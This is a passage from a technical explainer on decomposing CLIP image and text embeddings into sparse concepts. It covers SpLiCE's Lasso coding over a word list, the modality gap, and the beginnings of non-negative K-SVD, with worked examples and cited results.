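# Decomposing CLIP embeddings into concepts with non-negative K-SVD, sparse NMF and sparse autoencoders, compared with Lasso coding

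## CLIP embeddings and what it means to decompose them

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a word or sentence into an embedding of the same length. In one common version of CLIP, that length is 512. Embeddings work well for classifying and searching pictures, but their numbers are hard to interpret because no single coordinate stands for "dog" or "beach".

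One remedy is to rewrite the embedding as a weighted sum of a few concepts. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) did this in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, using a fixed list of common words as the concepts and the Lasso to find the weights. Non-negative K-SVD, non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) with a sparsity penalty, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead learn the concepts from a collection of embeddings.

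### How CLIP learns and how it classifies

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with the text that accompanied it. Training runs in batches. From N pairs the two encoders produce N image embeddings x₁, …, x_N and N text embeddings y₁, …, y_N, all scaled to length 1, and the task is to pick out the N true pairs among the N² possible ones. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, give the loss for matching images to texts as

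L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(xᵢ·yᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ/τ) ]

The fraction is the probability that CLIP gives to the right caption for image i. A second loss of the same form matches texts to images, and training minimises the average of the two losses. CLIP learns the temperature τ along with its other parameters, and τ ended up at 1/100.

For vectors of length 1, the dot product x·y equals the cosine of the angle between them. The loss depends on the embeddings only through these cosines, so people compare CLIP embeddings by cosine similarity and ignore their length. Euclidean distance between unit vectors would give the same ranking, since its square is 2(1 − cosine).

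Because the temperature is low, small differences in cosine similarity produce large differences in probability. If the right caption's cosine similarity to an image is only 0.05 higher than a wrong caption's, dividing by the temperature of 1/100 gives a difference of 5 in the exponent, which makes the right caption about 150 times as probable. A true pair therefore has to be closer than the false pairs, but not necessarily close in absolute terms.

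Zero-shot classification uses the same comparison and requires no training on the classes. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", embeds the sentences and the image, and picks the class whose sentence has the highest cosine with the image. Zero-shot accuracy can also be used to test a decomposition, by replacing each image embedding with the version rebuilt from concepts and counting how often the correct class still has the highest cosine. A stricter test is cosine reconstruction, the cosine between the original embedding and the rebuilt one.

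### The template that the four methods share

Put n embeddings of dimension d side by side as the columns of a matrix Z. All four methods look for two smaller pieces whose product comes close to it:

Z ≈ DW, or for a single embedding, z ≈ Dw = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_m d_m

D is the dictionary. Each of its m columns is an atom, a direction in the embedding space and a candidate concept. The column w is the code of the embedding z. It holds one weight per atom, most of them zero, and k is the number of active atoms, those with non-zero weights. The dictionary is overcomplete when m exceeds d. Bhalla and colleagues' list of 15,000 words and two-word phrases gives about 29 times as many atoms as the embedding's 512 dimensions.

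For example, suppose a photograph of a dog on a beach has the two-dimensional embedding z = (0.8, 0.6), and the dictionary holds two atoms, "dog" = (1, 0) and "beach" = (0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1. Only "beach" has a nonzero second coordinate, so its weight must be 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. That weight also contributes 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 to the first coordinate, so the weight on "dog" must be 0.8 − 0.45 = 0.35. The exact code is (0.35, 0.75), with k = 2.

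The photograph's cosines with "dog" and "beach" are 0.8 and 0.96, both higher than the corresponding weights. The two atoms overlap, with a cosine of 0.6 between them, so the photograph's cosines count the shared part twice, while the code divides it between the atoms. A dictionary's coherence is the largest absolute cosine between any two of its atoms.

Adding a third atom that points along z, called "dog on a beach", makes the dictionary overcomplete. The photograph then has a second exact code, (0, 0, 1), and infinitely many blends of the two codes are also exact. The new code is preferred if the goal is to use few active atoms. Sparsity can therefore determine which code to report for a given dictionary, but whether "dog on a beach" counts as one concept or two depends on the atoms, and different dictionaries may reconstruct the same data about equally well.

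Methods usually fit the template by minimising the squared error ‖Z − DW‖² under some restrictions. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) argues that unsupervised concept extraction methods differ only in those restrictions, and lists NMF and SAEs as two cases. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) also treats the two as decompositions within one framework. Lasso coding has the same form, but with D held fixed. The four methods compare as follows.

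| Method | Fixed in advance | Learned or solved for | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso coding (SpLiCE) | The dictionary (embeddings of a word list) and the strength of the penalty | Codes only, one embedding at a time | Codes ≥ 0, with a penalty on the sum of the weights |
| Non-negative K-SVD | The number of atoms and the maximum k | Dictionary and codes, in alternation | Codes ≥ 0 with at most k active atoms; atoms of length 1, and in the original version also ≥ 0 |
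| Sparse NMF | The number of atoms and the strength of the penalty | Dictionary and codes | Codes ≥ 0 with a sparsity penalty; atoms ≥ 0 |
| Sparse autoencoder | The number of atoms, and either k or the strength of a penalty | Dictionary, encoder weights and offsets | Codes come from the encoder, usually ≥ 0; atoms usually of length 1, with either sign |

Lasso coding, K-SVD and NMF find a code's weights by solving an optimisation problem, whereas an SAE computes them in one step with a feedforward encoder. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes this step as w = σ(Eᵀ(z − b₀) + b) and the reconstruction as ẑ = Dw + b₀. Here E is the encoder's weight matrix, b₀ and b are learned offsets, and σ is a simple function such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The encoder is fast, but its single layer limits how good the code can be.

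All four methods rebuild the embedding as a linear function of the code, but they compute the code from the embedding non-linearly. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) suggests that this non-linearity, which principal component analysis lacks, may be essential for extracting concepts. Much of the non-linearity comes from requiring the weights to be non-negative.

### Why the weights are non-negative

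Bhalla and colleagues want a decomposition to show what a picture is made of, which a negative weight does not do. A few words, such as "day" and "night", have an opposite that could serve as their negative, but "tiger" does not, so a reader would have to guess what "minus 0.3 tiger" means.

CLIP does not generally embed opposites in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues embedded 71 pairs of a word and its antonym and found an average cosine of 0.72, whereas vectors pointing in opposite directions have a cosine of −1. Subtracting the average concept vector lowered the figure to 0.14, which is close to unrelated. Putting "not" in front of a word separated the embeddings even less, as the cosine between a concept and its negation averaged 0.87 before this centring and 0.61 after it. So a negative weight on "tiger" does not point towards the phrase "not tiger" in CLIP's space either.

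They also ran their method with negative weights allowed. Cosine reconstruction improved slightly, but the active concepts moved further from the words people had used in captions of the same images. The caption result is weaker evidence than the antonym figures because captions rarely mention what is absent. The test would therefore penalize a correct statement that a picture contains no tiger as well as a meaningless one.

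There is a catch, however. Papyan, Romano and Elad (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding*, show that a ban on negative weights need not restrict anything. Take any code w with mixed signs and split it into its positive part w₊ and its negative part w₋, so that w = w₊ + w₋. Then

Dw = Dw₊ + (−D)(−w₋)

and both w₊ and −w₋ are non-negative. Every signed code over D is thus a non-negative code over the doubled dictionary [D, −D], with the same number of active atoms.

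In the two-dimensional case, the only exact code for the embedding (0.8, −0.6) over "dog" and "beach" is (1.25, −0.75), or "dog minus beach". If the weights must be non-negative, the closest reconstruction is 0.8 of "dog" alone, which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the embedding. Adding the atom "minus beach" = (−0.6, −0.8) to the dictionary brings the negative concept back and allows an exact non-negative code, 1.25 "dog" plus 0.75 "minus beach".

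The constraint therefore binds only if the dictionary contains no opposite atoms, and the methods differ in whether they exclude them. A word list largely does, because even antonyms have embeddings that are far from opposite. Ordinary NMF always does, because two vectors without negative coordinates cannot have a negative cosine. An SAE allows atoms with coordinates of either sign, as does any version of K-SVD or NMF that lifts the restriction on D, so these methods can produce a pair d and −d. Such a pair is not always a fault (the atom opposite "day" might fire on night scenes), but someone has to find out what the second atom means. Measuring coherence can reveal the pair, since exact opposites raise it to its maximum of 1.

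### The modality gap

The way CLIP separates images from text also causes problems for non-negative sums. Liang and colleagues found that image embeddings and text embeddings occupy two completely separate regions of the sphere, so a picture of a dog and the text "a photo of a dog" do not have nearly the same embedding. They named this separation the modality gap and measured it as the distance between the mean image embedding and the mean text embedding, which was 0.82 on 5,000 captioned photographs from the MSCOCO dataset.

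Liang and colleagues explain the gap between image and text embeddings by first noting that each encoder uses only a narrow cone of the space. In CLIP, two randomly chosen images had an average cosine of 0.47, and two texts 0.51, whereas vectors spread evenly over the sphere would average zero. Encoders with random weights already produce such cones, and the cone differs with each random initialization, so CLIP's image and text embeddings are separated before training begins. Training does not close this gap. In small models trained from scratch, it grew from 1.19 to 1.30 with ordinary initialization. When Liang and colleagues first rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings, so that the gap began near 0.04, training widened it to 0.75.

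The low temperature seems to contribute a lot to this gap. *Cross the Gap* (2025) reports a gap of 0.007 for a CLIP model fine-tuned at a temperature of 1, against 0.88 at a temperature of 0.01. It also reports 0.80 to 0.82 for OpenCLIP, an open re-creation of CLIP, and 0.49 to 0.57 for SLIP, a related model trained with an added image-only loss. Researchers still dispute the cause, though it matters less for decomposition than the offset itself. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists mismatched pairs, too little training, and an imbalance of information in the data as rival explanations.

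The offset between image and text embeddings matters because non-negative sums of atoms can reach only part of the embedding space. Rocchi and colleagues point out that all the non-negative combinations of a set of atoms form a cone, which they call the concept cone. If the atoms are word embeddings, which cluster in the text region, their sums stay in that region too, and an image embedding lies outside it. A dictionary learned from image embeddings avoids this problem when reconstructing images, but the offset becomes a problem again when someone tries to label its atoms with words.

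The usual way to align image and text embeddings is to subtract from each one the mean of its own modality, then rescale the result to length 1. Bhalla and colleagues took the image mean from MSCOCO and the text mean from their own word list. Before alignment, the average cosine was around 0.3 between two images or two captions, and near zero between an image and a caption. Afterwards all three averages were zero. To get back to an ordinary CLIP embedding, they add the image mean to the rebuilt vector and rescale again. When they skipped the alignment, zero-shot accuracy, cosine reconstruction and the match with captions all got worse.

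Anyone who centers CLIP embeddings must choose which mean to subtract. *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (2025) describes GR-CLIP, a search method that uses one mean for queries, another for longer texts and a third for images, each computed from about 10,000 samples. It uses a separate query mean for a dataset with unusually short queries. If short and long texts need different means, a word list should also have its own, as it does in SpLiCE.

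Centring appears to remove little information about what an individual image shows. When Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the image mean over their word list, they got "closeup", "flickr" and "posed", which describe photographs in general. But centring can still affect classification. The score of class j for an image x contains the term μ·yⱼ, where μ is the image mean. This term is the same for every image but favours some classes over others, so removing it can raise or lower accuracy. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) reports that centring changed CLIP's accuracy by anything from −4.2 points on a dataset of flowers to +4.1 on one of satellite images, with prompts written for each dataset. An accuracy difference of a few points between a centred decomposition and raw CLIP may therefore come from the centring rather than the concepts.

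The learned offset b₀ in an SAE can take the place of the mean, while the other methods need the mean subtracted in a separate step.

Centring also affects the signs of the coordinates. Once the mean is subtracted, each coordinate averages zero over the data, so unless it is constant, it must be positive for some embeddings and negative for others. Rescaling to length 1 does not change these signs. Raw CLIP embeddings can also contain negative values, because neither encoder ends in a layer that removes them. Ordinary NMF cannot reproduce negative values, because it requires D and W to be non-negative, which makes their product non-negative too. Semi-NMF can, because it keeps the codes non-negative but lets the atoms have entries of either sign. This also allows opposite atoms, which NMF rules out.

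## Lasso coding over a fixed list of words

SpLiCE, the Lasso method of Bhalla and colleagues, needs no separate step for naming its concepts because every atom is the embedding of a word. However, its codes can only include words on the list.

### The word list

The words come from the captions of LAION-400M, a public dataset of about 400 million image-text pairs. Bhalla and colleagues filtered out unsafe samples, took the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 two-word phrases, and removed near-duplicates with a cosine similarity above 0.9.

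SpLiCE uses a general list so that nobody has to choose concepts for each new task. The list is long, but explanations stay readable because they show only the active words. The first version of SpLiCE had only single words and gave "butter chicken" as an example of a concept it could not express. Adding two-word phrases partly fixes this.

The source of the words seems to matter less than their number. On CIFAR100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 everyday classes, 10,000 words from MSCOCO captions did almost exactly as well as 10,000 from LAION. Cutting either list to 5,000 words left cosine reconstruction unchanged but lowered zero-shot accuracy.

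Centring the list to offset the modality gap also changes which embeddings a non-negative sum can reach. Before rescaling, the centred word embeddings add up to zero. After rescaling, they still add up to zero if each is weighted by its length before rescaling, which is positive. Adding a large enough multiple of this zero sum to any signed combination of words makes every weight positive without changing the result. Non-negative sums of the centred words can therefore reach everything that signed sums can. However, an image may need many more words when negative weights aren't allowed, so the constraint only has an effect together with sparsity.

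### From counting words to the Lasso

Ideally, SpLiCE would find the shortest list of words that describes an image well enough. With z now standing for the centred image embedding, that problem is

minimise the number of non-zero weights in w, subject to w ≥ 0 and cos(z, Dw) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is a small tolerance. Solving this exactly is hopeless for a long list, since there are about 10³⁵ ways to choose ten words from 15,000. Bhalla and colleagues replace it with an easier problem in two steps.

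The first step swaps the number of active words for the sum of the weights, ‖w‖₁, and trades that sum off against the cosine. The problem becomes to maximise cos(z, Dw) − λ‖w‖₁, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For vectors of length 1, squared distance is 2(1 − cosine), so this is the same as minimising

‖Dw/‖Dw‖ − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁

The second step drops the division by ‖Dw‖, which gives the Lasso with non-negative weights:

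minimise ‖Dw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁, subject to w ≥ 0

Bhalla and colleagues drop the division because it makes the problem non-convex, so a solver can get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. The division would also keep the penalty from reducing the number of words, because the penalty could always be made negligible by shrinking all the weights. Scaling every weight down by a factor of 1,000, for example, cuts the penalty to a thousandth but does not change the direction of Dw or the cosine. Without the division, tiny weights leave Dw far too short to match z.

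The change does have a side effect. Expanding the square shows that the Lasso problem is equivalent to maximising

Dw·z − ½‖Dw‖² − λ‖w‖₁

and the last two terms both favour a short Dw. The rebuilt vectors do come out short in practice, so Bhalla and colleagues rescale them to length 1 after solving.

### Shrinkage in the dog-and-beach example

The photograph of a dog on a beach from the previous section shows what the penalty does to the weights. Its embedding is z = (0.8, 0.6), and the atoms are "dog" = (1, 0) and "beach" = (0.6, 0.8). As long as both weights are positive, setting the derivatives of the Lasso objective to zero gives

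w_dog + 0.6 w_beach = 0.8 − λ
0.6 w_dog + w_beach = 0.96 − λ

The photograph's cosine is 0.8 with "dog" and 0.96 with "beach", and the cosine between the two words is 0.6. The solution is w_dog = 0.35 − 0.625λ and w_beach = 0.75 − 0.625λ.

| λ | "dog" | "beach" | Share of "dog" in the total | Length of Dw | Cosine with z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 32% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.2875 | 0.6875 | 29% | 0.89 | 0.9997 |
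| 0.3 | 0.1625 | 0.5625 | 22% | 0.67 | 0.996 |
| 0.56 | 0 | 0.40 | 0% | 0.40 | 0.96 |

At λ = 0.1, both weights have shrunk by 0.0625, but the direction of the rebuilt vector has barely changed. At λ = 0.56, the weight on "dog" reaches zero. This leaves one active word, whose weight keeps falling until it reaches zero at λ = 0.96.

Rescaling the rebuilt vector to length 1 corrects its length but not the proportions of the weights. The penalty subtracts the same amount from both weights, which is a larger fraction of the smaller one. At λ = 0.3, "dog" has 22% of the total weight instead of 32%. The weights in a SpLiCE code therefore understate the minor concepts in a picture relative to the major ones. Refitting the active words without the penalty would remove this distortion but would not restore words the penalty had eliminated.

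The residual z − Dw is the part of the embedding that the code leaves unexplained. At the solution, every active word has a dot product of exactly λ with the residual, and no inactive word has a higher one. In the same example at λ = 0.56, the residual is (0.56, 0.28) and its dot product with either word is 0.56, so "dog" is on the border between active and inactive. A word can therefore have a high cosine with the image and still get no weight if the words already in the code account for most of the overlap.

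The sum of the weights is also a reasonable stand-in for the number of nonzero weights, at least when all atoms have length 1. Suppose the dictionary also contains the atom "dog on a beach", which points along z. The weights in an exact code with "dog" and "beach" add up to 1.10, while an exact code with only the new atom has a weight of 1, so the Lasso selects the single atom.

### Computing the codes

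Bhalla and colleagues mostly used the Lasso solver in the Python library scikit-learn, with non-negative weights. A penalty of about 0.2 gave between 15 and 30 active words per image on most datasets. They aimed for this range because Ramaswamy and colleagues had put the useful limit at 32 concepts in a 2022 study of concept-based explanations. Scikit-learn divides the squared error by twice the number of coordinates, so for embeddings of length 512, λ = 0.2 in the formula above corresponds to a setting of about 0.0004 in the library.

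For large datasets they wrote a second solver that runs on a graphics card and handles about a thousand images at once. It uses ADMM (alternating direction method of multipliers), which splits a hard problem into two easy ones and forces their answers to agree. One copy of the code, w, fits the embedding. A second copy, v, obeys the penalty and the ban on negative weights. A third vector, u, accumulates the disagreement between them. Each round updates all three:

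w ← (2DᵀD + ρI)⁻¹ (2Dᵀz + ρ(v − u))
v ← max(w + u − 2λ/ρ, 0)
u ← u + w − v

The constant ρ, which Bhalla and colleagues set to 5, controls how strongly the method penalizes differences between the two copies. The first line solves a least-squares problem, and its matrix inverse is the same for every image, so the solver computes it only once. The second line subtracts a constant from each weight and replaces negative results with zero, which makes the weights sparse. The method converged in fewer than 1,000 rounds, and its accuracy and cosine reconstruction on CIFAR100 about matched scikit-learn's. Because the problem is convex, two solvers that both converge must reach the same objective value.

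### When a sparse sum of words should exist

Nothing so far guarantees that an image embedding is close to a sum of a few word embeddings. Bhalla and colleagues give conditions under which it would be. They suppose that each image or text arises from a vector ω of concept strengths, none of them negative, and a vector ε of non-semantic factors, such as camera angle and lighting in a photograph or sentence structure in a caption. They then assume the following:

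- Each input contains few concepts, so ω has at most α non-zero entries.
- CLIP's encoders ignore ε.
- The embedding is a linear function of ω.
- An image and a text with the same ω have the same embedding.
- A text that expresses a single concept is just the word for that concept.

To prove this, let eᵢ stand for concept i alone at strength 1, so that ω = Σᵢ ωᵢeᵢ. By linearity, the image embedding is the sum of ωᵢ times the embedding of an image containing only concept i. Since images and texts with the same concepts have the same embedding, the embedding of that image equals dᵢ, the embedding of word i. The image embedding is therefore Σᵢ ωᵢdᵢ, which has at most α non-zero terms and whose weights are the concept strengths.

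Several of these conditions fail for real CLIP embeddings, some of them badly. The embeddings can't be exactly linear in the concept strengths, because doubling every strength would double the embedding, but CLIP embeddings are rescaled to length 1. At best, an embedding's direction depends roughly linearly on the concepts. Bhalla and colleagues offer evidence of linearity in a toy setting, but this doesn't show that it holds for ordinary photographs. A sum of words also can't represent relations between concepts, so "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" would get the same code. This may do less harm with CLIP than with a better model, since earlier work found that models of this kind often treat a sentence as an unordered bag of words.

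The least accurate assumption is that images and texts share embeddings. The modality gap makes this false for raw embeddings, and centring aligns only the average image and text embeddings. Bhalla and colleagues report that, with or without centring, photographs in MSCOCO are less similar to their own captions than a word is to the same word preceded by "not". After centring, the cosine similarity between a word and its negated form is 0.61, so the average for a photograph and its caption is below 0.61, whereas the assumption requires 1.

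CLIP probably does not ignore the non-semantic factors either. SpLiCE assigns weight to some entries in the list that describe how a photograph was taken rather than what it shows. For example, when Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the mean image embedding over the centred list, "angle view" was one of the active phrases.

Even if all five conditions held, the Lasso might return a different code, because the proof shows only that a sparse code exists, and an overcomplete dictionary can allow others. A standard result in sparse coding is that minimising the sum of the weights recovers an exact code if it has fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active atoms, where μ is the coherence of the dictionary. With a coherence of 0.9, this covers only codes with one active word. Recovery often works well beyond this worst-case bound, but the theory doesn't guarantee that the 15 to 30 words in a typical SpLiCE code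 are the "true" ones.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so SpLiCE may still work even though they fail. Without them, the method has to be judged by its results.

### How much of the embedding survives

When Lasso coding uses few enough words to be readable, the cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the original embedding is low. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) proposes a different decomposition and uses SpLiCE as its baseline. Its own reconstructions of ImageNet image embeddings improved as the number of concepts grew. With the same number of concepts, they were worse for a larger CLIP model with 768-dimensional embeddings than for one with 512, so larger embeddings may need longer explanations.

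Zero-shot accuracy holds up much better. Bhalla and colleagues reported these figures in 2024 for codes with 20 to 35 active words:

| Dataset | Original CLIP embedding | Rebuilt from words |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| STL10 (ten everyday classes) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| VOC 2007 (objects) | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Classification can stay accurate despite a low cosine because it uses little of the embedding. Choosing between two classes depends only on the image's dot product with the difference between their text embeddings. A sum of words can preserve those few directions while losing most of the detail that distinguishes one picture of a dog from another. Performance drops more on tasks that need this detail. With about 50 active words, recall when matching images and captions falls by about 15%.

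With 512 active words, SpLiCE matched or slightly exceeded the original accuracy on CIFAR100, MIT States (objects in various states, such as "sliced" fruit) and ImageNet. This is little evidence that the words are good concepts. In a 512-dimensional space, any non-negative sum of atoms can be rewritten as a non-negative sum of at most 512 of them, and non-negative sums of the centred words can produce any vector in their span. A large dictionary of random directions could do the same.

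Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) later reported less favourable results in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, where SpLiCE cut accuracy on ImageNet from 61.9% to 42.9%. They also measured faithfulness, which is how well the rebuilt embeddings reproduce the predictions of the original ones, correct or not. SpLiCE scored 51.3% on ImageNet, 51.8% on Food101 (dishes) and only 26.1% on Flowers102 (flower species). They were promoting a rival method, and SpLiCE's results depend on the penalty, but Bhalla and colleagues had also found SpLiCE weak on ImageNet.

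How much this loss of accuracy matters depends on how SpLiCE is used. Rocchi and colleagues class it as primarily an interpretation method rather than a classifier. Someone who uses it to interpret CLIP still classifies with the original embedding and loses no accuracy. SpLiCE's accuracy drop then measures how much of the basis for CLIP's decisions is missing from the explanation, which is most of it on Flowers102.

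### Whether the words describe the image

Bhalla and colleagues ran a user study comparing SpLiCE's explanations with those of two other methods. The label-free concept bottleneck model trains a classifier on top of concept scores, while IP-OMP selects text explanations by orthogonal matching pursuit and allows negative weights. Participants saw 20 random ImageNet pictures that the models had classified correctly, each with the top six concepts from SpLiCE and from one of the other two methods. They rated the explanations for relevance to the picture, relevance to the prediction, and informativeness. They significantly preferred SpLiCE to both other methods for relevance to the picture and for informativeness (p < 0.01).

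The study supports SpLiCE as a way of describing pictures, but it is limited as evidence about CLIP. Participants saw the picture, not the embedding, so they could only judge whether the words were plausible. The study also does not compare word lists with the other three methods covered here, because neither of the alternatives it tested learned its dictionary from embeddings.

Changing the weights comes closer to testing what they do. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, Bhalla and colleagues set the weights of words for glasses to zero, rebuilt the embeddings, and checked whether a zero-shot classifier and a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the codes) could still detect glasses. They used gender recognition as a control.

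| Classifier | Glasses, before | Glasses, after | Gender, before | Gender, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, on rebuilt embeddings | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Linear probe, on codes | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The intervention is fairly selective, since gender accuracy barely changes, but it is incomplete. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50, so the zero-shot classifier keeps half of its advantage over chance (0.19 of 0.38) after the words for glasses are removed. Other active words must still carry information about glasses, as one would expect from a dictionary full of overlapping atoms. SpLiCE therefore can't be relied on to guarantee that a model cannot use some attribute.

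A second intervention used the Waterbirds dataset, which mostly shows land birds against land and water birds against water, so classifiers learn to rely on the background. Removing "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and phrases containing "forest" from a probe raised its accuracy on water birds pictured on land from 0.48 to 0.60. Its accuracy on land birds pictured on land fell only from 0.98 to 0.97.

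Averaging the codes over a class also reveals facts about datasets that people can check. "Bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts in the "woman" class of CIFAR100, and a manual search found at least 8 women in bikinis among that class's 100 test pictures. In ImageNet's "bakery" class, the second most common concept was "cupcake", and 7 of the 50 test pictures were close-ups of cupcakes.

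Other results are harder to interpret, even though the dictionary is made of words. "Doll" was the seventh most common concept for "kimono", although every picture in the class showed a real person. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to a bias in CLIP or in its training captions. "Doll" may instead help to approximate something that the list has no better word for, and we can't tell which from the code alone. For "face powder", the fifth most common concept was "benefit", which is the name of a cosmetics brand.

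### Extensions and criticisms

Peirone and colleagues object to fitting each image separately because they think it can encourage shortcuts and ignores how concepts relate across images. They also argue that, because of the modality gap, an image embedding should not be required to match a sum of word embeddings exactly.

Their alternative, GRACE, keeps a fixed word list but trains a network to produce the codes. It computes the cosines between the image and all the words, a small network scales down the irrelevant ones, and a softmax turns the result into positive weights that add up to 1. GRACE also learns a rotation (or reflection) that moves the word embeddings towards the image embeddings without changing the angles between the words. It is trained to make each rebuilt embedding closer to its own original than to other images, and to make the cosines between rebuilt images match those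 between the originals, rather than to minimise the squared error.

GRACE reached 48.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 42.9% for SpLiCE, and its faithfulness on Flowers102 was 41.8%, compared with 26.1%. The two methods used different word lists, which may explain part of the difference. GRACE was also trained on ImageNet, yet its accuracy there was still almost 14 points below CLIP's.

Peirone and colleagues compared GRACE and SpLiCE on videos by measuring how well the similarity between two videos' codes agreed with human similarity ratings. GRACE had the higher average correlation (0.563 against 0.509) and a large lead when people rated locations, but SpLiCE did better when they rated the main objects. SpLiCE's advantage on objects fits an earlier observation by Bhalla and colleagues that its codes consist mostly of nouns, perhaps because a noun like "lemon" already implies "yellow"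 and "fruit".

In another test, simple classifiers predicted the type of activity in a video, such as cooking or sports, from its code alone. Their predictions were better with SpLiCE codes than with GRACE codes (a mean average precision of 86.1 against 72.5), but they needed about 633 words with SpLiCE, compared with about 28 with GRACE. A person would struggle to follow information spread over that many words.

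Other researchers have applied SpLiCE to new kinds of embedding. Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026) used it in *What's in an Earth Embedding?* on models that turn a latitude and longitude into a vector. They used 2,000 common nouns from captions of satellite images and aimed for 5 to 20 active words. Most of these models have no matching text encoder, so they first had to fine-tune one to align with the location embeddings. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) uses SpLiCE on text embeddings and compares their codes before and after CoOp, a technique that replaces the words of a prompt with learned vectors. It includes no intervention test, so the changes in the codes are only descriptive.

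### What a fixed list leaves out

The clearest failures involve fine distinctions. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the weaker results on ImageNet to its many animal classes, such as "Boston bull", which a few common words cannot identify. The method describes dalmatians with words about dogs and about black and white spots. That may be enough to separate a dalmatian from a poodle, but many breeds have no such obvious mark. Adding the names of the ImageNet classes to the list raised accuracy considerably, but this works only if the user knows the classes in advance, and it gives up part of the appeal of a general list.

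Concepts without a short name are a related problem. Two-word phrases cover "butter chicken" but not an idea that takes a whole sentence to express. SpLiCE has to build such an idea from several entries, and each additional word increases the penalty. If a concept is common in the data but has no entry, this larger penalty applies to every image that contains it.

Some visual features may have no word. CLIP's image encoder can respond to a texture, layout or compression artefact that people rarely mention in captions. A word list can represent such a feature only through words whose embeddings happen to lie near it. Nothing in the code marks these words as substitutes, so they look like descriptions of the picture. The size of the residual shows how much the words failed to explain, but doesn't identify the missing features.

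A dictionary learned from image embeddings can have an atom for a breed, a scene or a texture even if no one has named it. Bhalla and colleagues found that such dictionaries reconstruct embeddings more closely than their word list, but that the word list gave better zero-shot accuracy.

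## How non-negative K-SVD learns a dictionary

K-SVD learns atoms from a collection of embeddings so that a weighted sum of only a few atoms approximates each embedding well. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) developed it in *K-SVD* for signals such as small patches of photographs. Their version allows negative weights, so it needs some changes before it can describe what a picture contains.

### The loop

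With the embeddings as the columns of Z, K-SVD tries to

minimise ‖Z − DW‖², subject to at most k non-zero weights in each column of W and atoms of length 1

Finding the best dictionary and codes together is too hard, so K-SVD alternates between them. It first holds the dictionary fixed and codes every embedding with at most k atoms. Then it refits each atom in turn, together with its weights, to the embeddings that use it. It repeats these two steps until the error stops falling.

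The name K-SVD comes from K-means, a clustering method that assigns each data point to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats. K-SVD is the same as K-means if k = 1 and every active weight must equal 1. With a larger k, K-SVD can represent a photograph of a dog on a beach with a "dog" atom and a "beach" atom, instead of assigning it to a single cluster as K-means must.

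Each refit updates an atom and its weights but never gives the atom to an embedding that was not already using it, so refitting alone is not enough. Aharon and colleagues warn that without the coding step, the algorithm would get stuck in a poor solution.

### Coding with at most k atoms

Even with a fixed dictionary, finding the best k atoms for an embedding is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. *A survey of sparse representation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2016) describes the greedy alternative, which makes the best choice at each step in the hope of a good overall result.

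Matching pursuit is the simplest greedy method. It picks the atom with the largest inner product with the embedding, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats the search on the residual. Take the photograph z = (0.8, 0.6) and the atoms "dog" = (1, 0) and "beach" = (0.6, 0.8) again. The inner products are 0.8 for "dog" and 0.96 for "beach", so matching pursuit picks "beach" with a weight of 0.96. The residual is

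(0.8, 0.6) − 0.96 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.224, −0.168)

Its inner product with "dog" is 0.224, so "dog" enters with that weight. The code (0.224, 0.96) is not exact, because the weight on "beach" was set before "dog" entered and includes the part that the two atoms share.

Orthogonal matching pursuit fixes this by using least squares to refit the weights of all the chosen atoms each time it adds one. Once it has chosen both atoms, it returns the exact code (0.35, 0.75).

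A non-negative version needs two changes. First, it compares signed inner products and ignores the negative ones. Ordinary matching pursuit compares their absolute values, so it might pick an atom that points away from the embedding and give it a negative weight. Second, the non-negative version replaces ordinary least squares with non-negative least squares, which finds the best weights among those that are zero or positive.

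Hosseini, Hülsmann and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Negative Kernel Sparse Coding for the Classification of Motion Data*, give such an algorithm for recordings of human movement. For ordinary vectors, it works as follows:

1. Start with no atoms, so that the residual r equals z.
2. Among the atoms not yet chosen, pick the one with the largest positive value of dⱼ·r.
3. Refit the weights of all the chosen atoms by non-negative least squares.
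4. Recompute r = z − Dw and return to step 2, stopping when the code has k non-zero weights.

If no atom has a positive inner product with the residual, the search can end early, because no non-negative code over the whole dictionary would have a smaller error.

The refit matters more in the non-negative case than in the signed case. After plain matching pursuit has reached the weights (0.224, 0.96), the residual is (0, −0.168), whose inner product with "beach" is −0.134. The signed method can therefore lower the weight on "beach" in its next step, but a method that only adds positive amounts would stay at (0.224, 0.96).

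### Where greedy choices go wrong

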